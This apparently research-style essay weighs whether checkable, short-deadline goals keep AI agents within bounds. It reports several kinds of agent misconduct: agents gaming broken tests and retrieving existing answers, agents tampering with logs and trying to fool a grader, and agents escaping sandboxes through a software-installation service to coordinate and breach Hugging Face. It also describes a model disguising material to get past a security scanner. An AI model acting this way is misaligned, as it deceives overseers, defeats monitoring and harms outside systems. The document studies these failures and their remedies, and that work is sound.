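Barak and Edelman hope that people can use an AI's ideas without handing over control. This depends partly on answers being easier to check than to find, as they are for many formal problems. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the result. Most computer scientists suspect that some problems have answers that are quick to check but always slow to find, but nobody has proved it.

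Whether a checkable goal keeps an agent within bounds depends a lot on what the checker has to establish. A flaw in a program is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, but showing that there are no flaws is much harder. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take about 585 years, so programmers test a sample instead. If a fault affects one input in a million, 1,000 random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

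A proof can cover every input, but, as Kosoy objects, someone first has to specify exactly what the program should do. An agent that wanted to plant a fault would have the easier task, since it could choose where to put it.

Checking loses more of its advantage when harm is delayed or people disagree about the standard. Code that lacks a security precaution, for example, can pass every ordinary test. If two experts disagree about whether a policy report is good, an agent rewarded by one of them learns that expert's taste. So Barak and Edelman are right about the parts of a job that someone can specify precisely and observe when the work is delivered. It is unclear how much real work fits that description. Programming should be close to the best case, but many of its checks are bad.

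### Broken tests and borrowed answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks reviewed by people for quality. In each, an AI must fix a problem from a real software project, and a program tests the fix. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended replacing it. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve. According to the website Useful Machines, 59.4% of those tasks had significant faults in their tests or descriptions, and some tests rejected solutions that worked.

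That comes to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The other 362 are probably less flawed, since a model that solves a task consistently shows that the task can be passed. But models may have solved some from memory, because the tasks come from public code that developers also use for training.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In July it audited that one too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that many were too strict, too vague or misleading because they came from real projects. For example, a test might require the names that the original programmer used, even though the task description never mentions them.

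Some models also looked up the answers. Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieved an existing fix from the project's history or the public web for 63% of its successful solutions, according to the software vendor Hyrax (2026). When Cursor blocked the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 percentage points of the original score, but blocking retrieval lowered it by only 14. If the restrictions had no other effect, the model could have solved roughly three-quarters of the tasks where it retrieved a fix without looking anything up. It retrieved those fixes anyway, and the tests scored them the same as fixes it worked out itself.

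Bad tests do more damage in training than in a benchmark, because when no honest solution can pass a task, cheating is the only behaviour that training can reward. If 30 of 100 training tasks are broken in this way, an honest agent that solves 80% of the others passes 56. An equally good agent that also cheats on the broken tasks, and gets away with it half the time, passes 71.

Cheating can also make a capability impossible to measure. METR (2026) found more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's task horizon depended almost entirely on what it did with such cases:

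| How METR counted cheating | Estimated task horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. A law that applied only to models with a task horizon above, say, 100 hours would cover or exempt this model depending on how it was scored.

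### The attack on Hugging Face

At the start of July, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which each agent has to use one specified weakness to break into a piece of software. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data from inside the system. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability and was relying on an isolated environment to contain them. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

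Each agent had a narrow goal, a program to check it and several days at most to reach it. But many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

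The agents weren't supposed to be able to communicate with each other, but they discovered that they could leave messages in an internal service meant for installing software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI going through the records. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

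Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted it for full marks. But the instructions said that only the specified weakness counted, and the agents expected a grader to read the record of their actions and disqualify them. They spent the next few days trying to get around this grader, which OpenAI had never set up.

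The agents tried to swap the target software for easier versions, falsify the records of their actions and interfere with the scoring. On 11 July, about 700 of them turned to Hugging Face to look for records of other test runs. They ran code inside the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In their written reasoning, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. Learning about the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. These percentages are rough because an AI model classified the reasoning and the investigators didn't check its work in detail. OpenAI's own report emphasizes solutions. The difference matters for test design because keeping answers secret won't stop an agent that is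 trying to learn about the scorer.

Both motives were about a score due within days, and no agent needed a long-term plan. But some agents considered what would happen after their own task ended. Several risked or gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others, and some left scripts that would report on the scorer after their own run ended. One noted that it wouldn't see the result but that sending it would be altruistic.

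An agent that pursued only its own score wouldn't do this. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes they carried the habit over to improvised channels. Many of the volunteers also reasoned that they could no longer succeed at their own task. A habit of helping other agents is a simpler explanation than a long-term goal, but it still means the deadline on each task didn't limit what the agent worked towards.

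The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so.

### Good results, broken instructions

An agent may break the rules even when it delivers an excellent result. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, OpenAI describes a long-running model working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement, and several later record-breaking entries built on it. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. To do so, it spent an hour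 finding a way out of its restricted environment, at a point where earlier models had given up.

On another occasion, the same model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised the material to get past the scanner and wrote that this was the purpose, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. The whole-run monitoring it added is meant to catch such sequences and can pause a run.

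Several odd actions together can be much stronger evidence of wrongdoing than one. Suppose 1% of runs involve an attempt to get around a rule, and an odd action occurs in 30% of those runs but only 10% of the others. Seeing it once raises the chance of wrongdoing from 1% to about 3%, which hardly justifies an interruption. Seeing five different odd actions, each with these same rates, raises it to 71% if they are independent. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents with the new safeguards, the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor.

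### Does the incident count against short horizons?

Opponents of a limit can point to the Hugging Face case as a counterexample. The agents had a task with a near deadline and a definite test of success, but they still sought passwords, access and allies, the instrumental goals that Cohen and colleagues associate with long-term planning. Like the cheap servers, these were worth having despite the deadline.

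Defenders of a limit can answer that these agents were doing long tasks, even though the deadline was short. Some had budgets for several days of work, and most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Their training had also rewarded results. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program it couldn't see. It copied the hidden original, submitted the copy and received the reward. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that probing of the surrounding computer systems also became more common in at least one of them.

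This answer works well for MONA's designers, because OpenAI did almost the opposite of what they recommend. It helps Barak and Edelman less, because a hacking exercise lasting a few days is short-term by their definition, so their limit would have allowed it. They could still say that the agents came nowhere near taking over anything. But a company that adopted only their limit would have had the same incident.

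The incident is therefore strong evidence that a checkable goal with a near deadline isn't enough to keep an agent within bounds, but it doesn't test whether short-sighted training would be enough.

OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the message board. This could mean that long runs change how agents behave, or only that they give agents more opportunities to find the board. If each agent had a constant 1% chance per hour of finding it, about 5% would do so within five hours and 52% within three days, even if their goals never changed.

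To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how the behaviour arose. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether specific training runs reinforced it, and whether a developer's planned fixes address the cause. Those questions were outside the scope of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, and OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained the research model. The most useful missing facts are how long the training tasks lasted and how far back through the agents' actions the final reward reached. The defenders' explanation would gain a lot of support if the reward reached back through thousands of actions, but would lose most of its support if the agents learned to cheat on tasks that took only a few.

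Researchers could get better evidence by training one copy of a model in the ordinary way and another with MONA, giving both the same impossible tasks in a sealed imitation of the internet, and varying how long they run. If the ordinary copy went beyond its task even in short runs, a cap on running time would be a poor safeguard. If the MONA copy stayed within bounds over several days, the length of the run would matter much less than the training. Nobody can run this experiment on the research model itself for now, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it.

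### Comparing the remedies

The easiest remedy is to repair the checks, starting with the tasks that nobody can pass, but those tasks are hard to identify. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken in the intended way. That would be at least 269 tasks, but only 198 have never been solved, so either the estimate is too high or some of the recorded solutions weren't legitimate.

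Developers could also reward an agent for reporting that a task can't be done. If a pass scored 1 and such a report scored 0.2, an agent with a 5% chance of cheating successfully would do better to report, and one with a 50% chance of solving the task honestly would keep working. But the agent would also give up on hard tasks it had a 10% chance of solving, and those are often the ones developers most want to measure.

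Monitoring is another kind of check. OpenAI says the system it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. At the time, it mainly monitored internal programming work and largely left out research runs. But alerts only help if staff act on them. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this sort of missed signal as a central finding of the company's report.

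Agents may also learn to interfere with the records that monitors depend on. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, all of which appeared to be small trials. METR said in June that it took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI had been able to notice and report it. METR might worry more if a later model seemed much better behaved, since that model could have learned to avoid detection.

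Narrowing an agent's permissions doesn't require knowing its goals. The Cursor study shows how much difference narrower permissions can make, and blocking access to a project's history takes little effort. But permissions work only if agents can't get around them. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents off the internet, but in late June they took over the software-installation service. OpenAI rebuilt the service on 6 July and restarted the tests the next day, and by 8 July agents had found another way out. The same service carried the agents' messages and gave them a route to the internet, so two barriers failed together. OpenAI now plans layers of protection that don't rely on one another.

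Instructions can narrow an agent's behaviour too. In OpenAI's early experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers use. That is a large effect for an easy measure, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once. If 10% of 20,000 agents would otherwise try to compromise outside systems, a hundredfold reduction still leaves 20, and a single agent started the main message board.

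Shorter runs would give each agent less time to find a way out, but a series of them can carry on a long project if the agents share a place to leave notes. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer went on to direct hundreds of other agents. Osogami's cap on consecutive actions doesn't address this either. Shorter runs also give up some of the most valuable results. The model OpenAI designed to work on its own for very long periods disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

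The most drastic change is to stop rewarding outcomes. Removing the score from ExploitGym alone would have done little, because ExploitGym was an evaluation and the agents had learned their habits in training. The change would have to be made during training, in tasks like the one where the agent copied the hidden program. If the agent gained access to the original program in a step before the submission, MONA would have kept the reward for the submission from reinforcing that step.

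OpenAI has chosen to keep reinforcement learning and add penalties for unsafe behaviour. This preserves more of what makes the models useful, but it relies on catching the cheating, and Christiano's argument about late penalties applies to any cheating the company catches only afterwards. Dropping outcome rewards avoids that problem but makes agents weaker. That loss is easiest to justify for agents that have to work for days with broad access on tasks that may turn out to be impossible.
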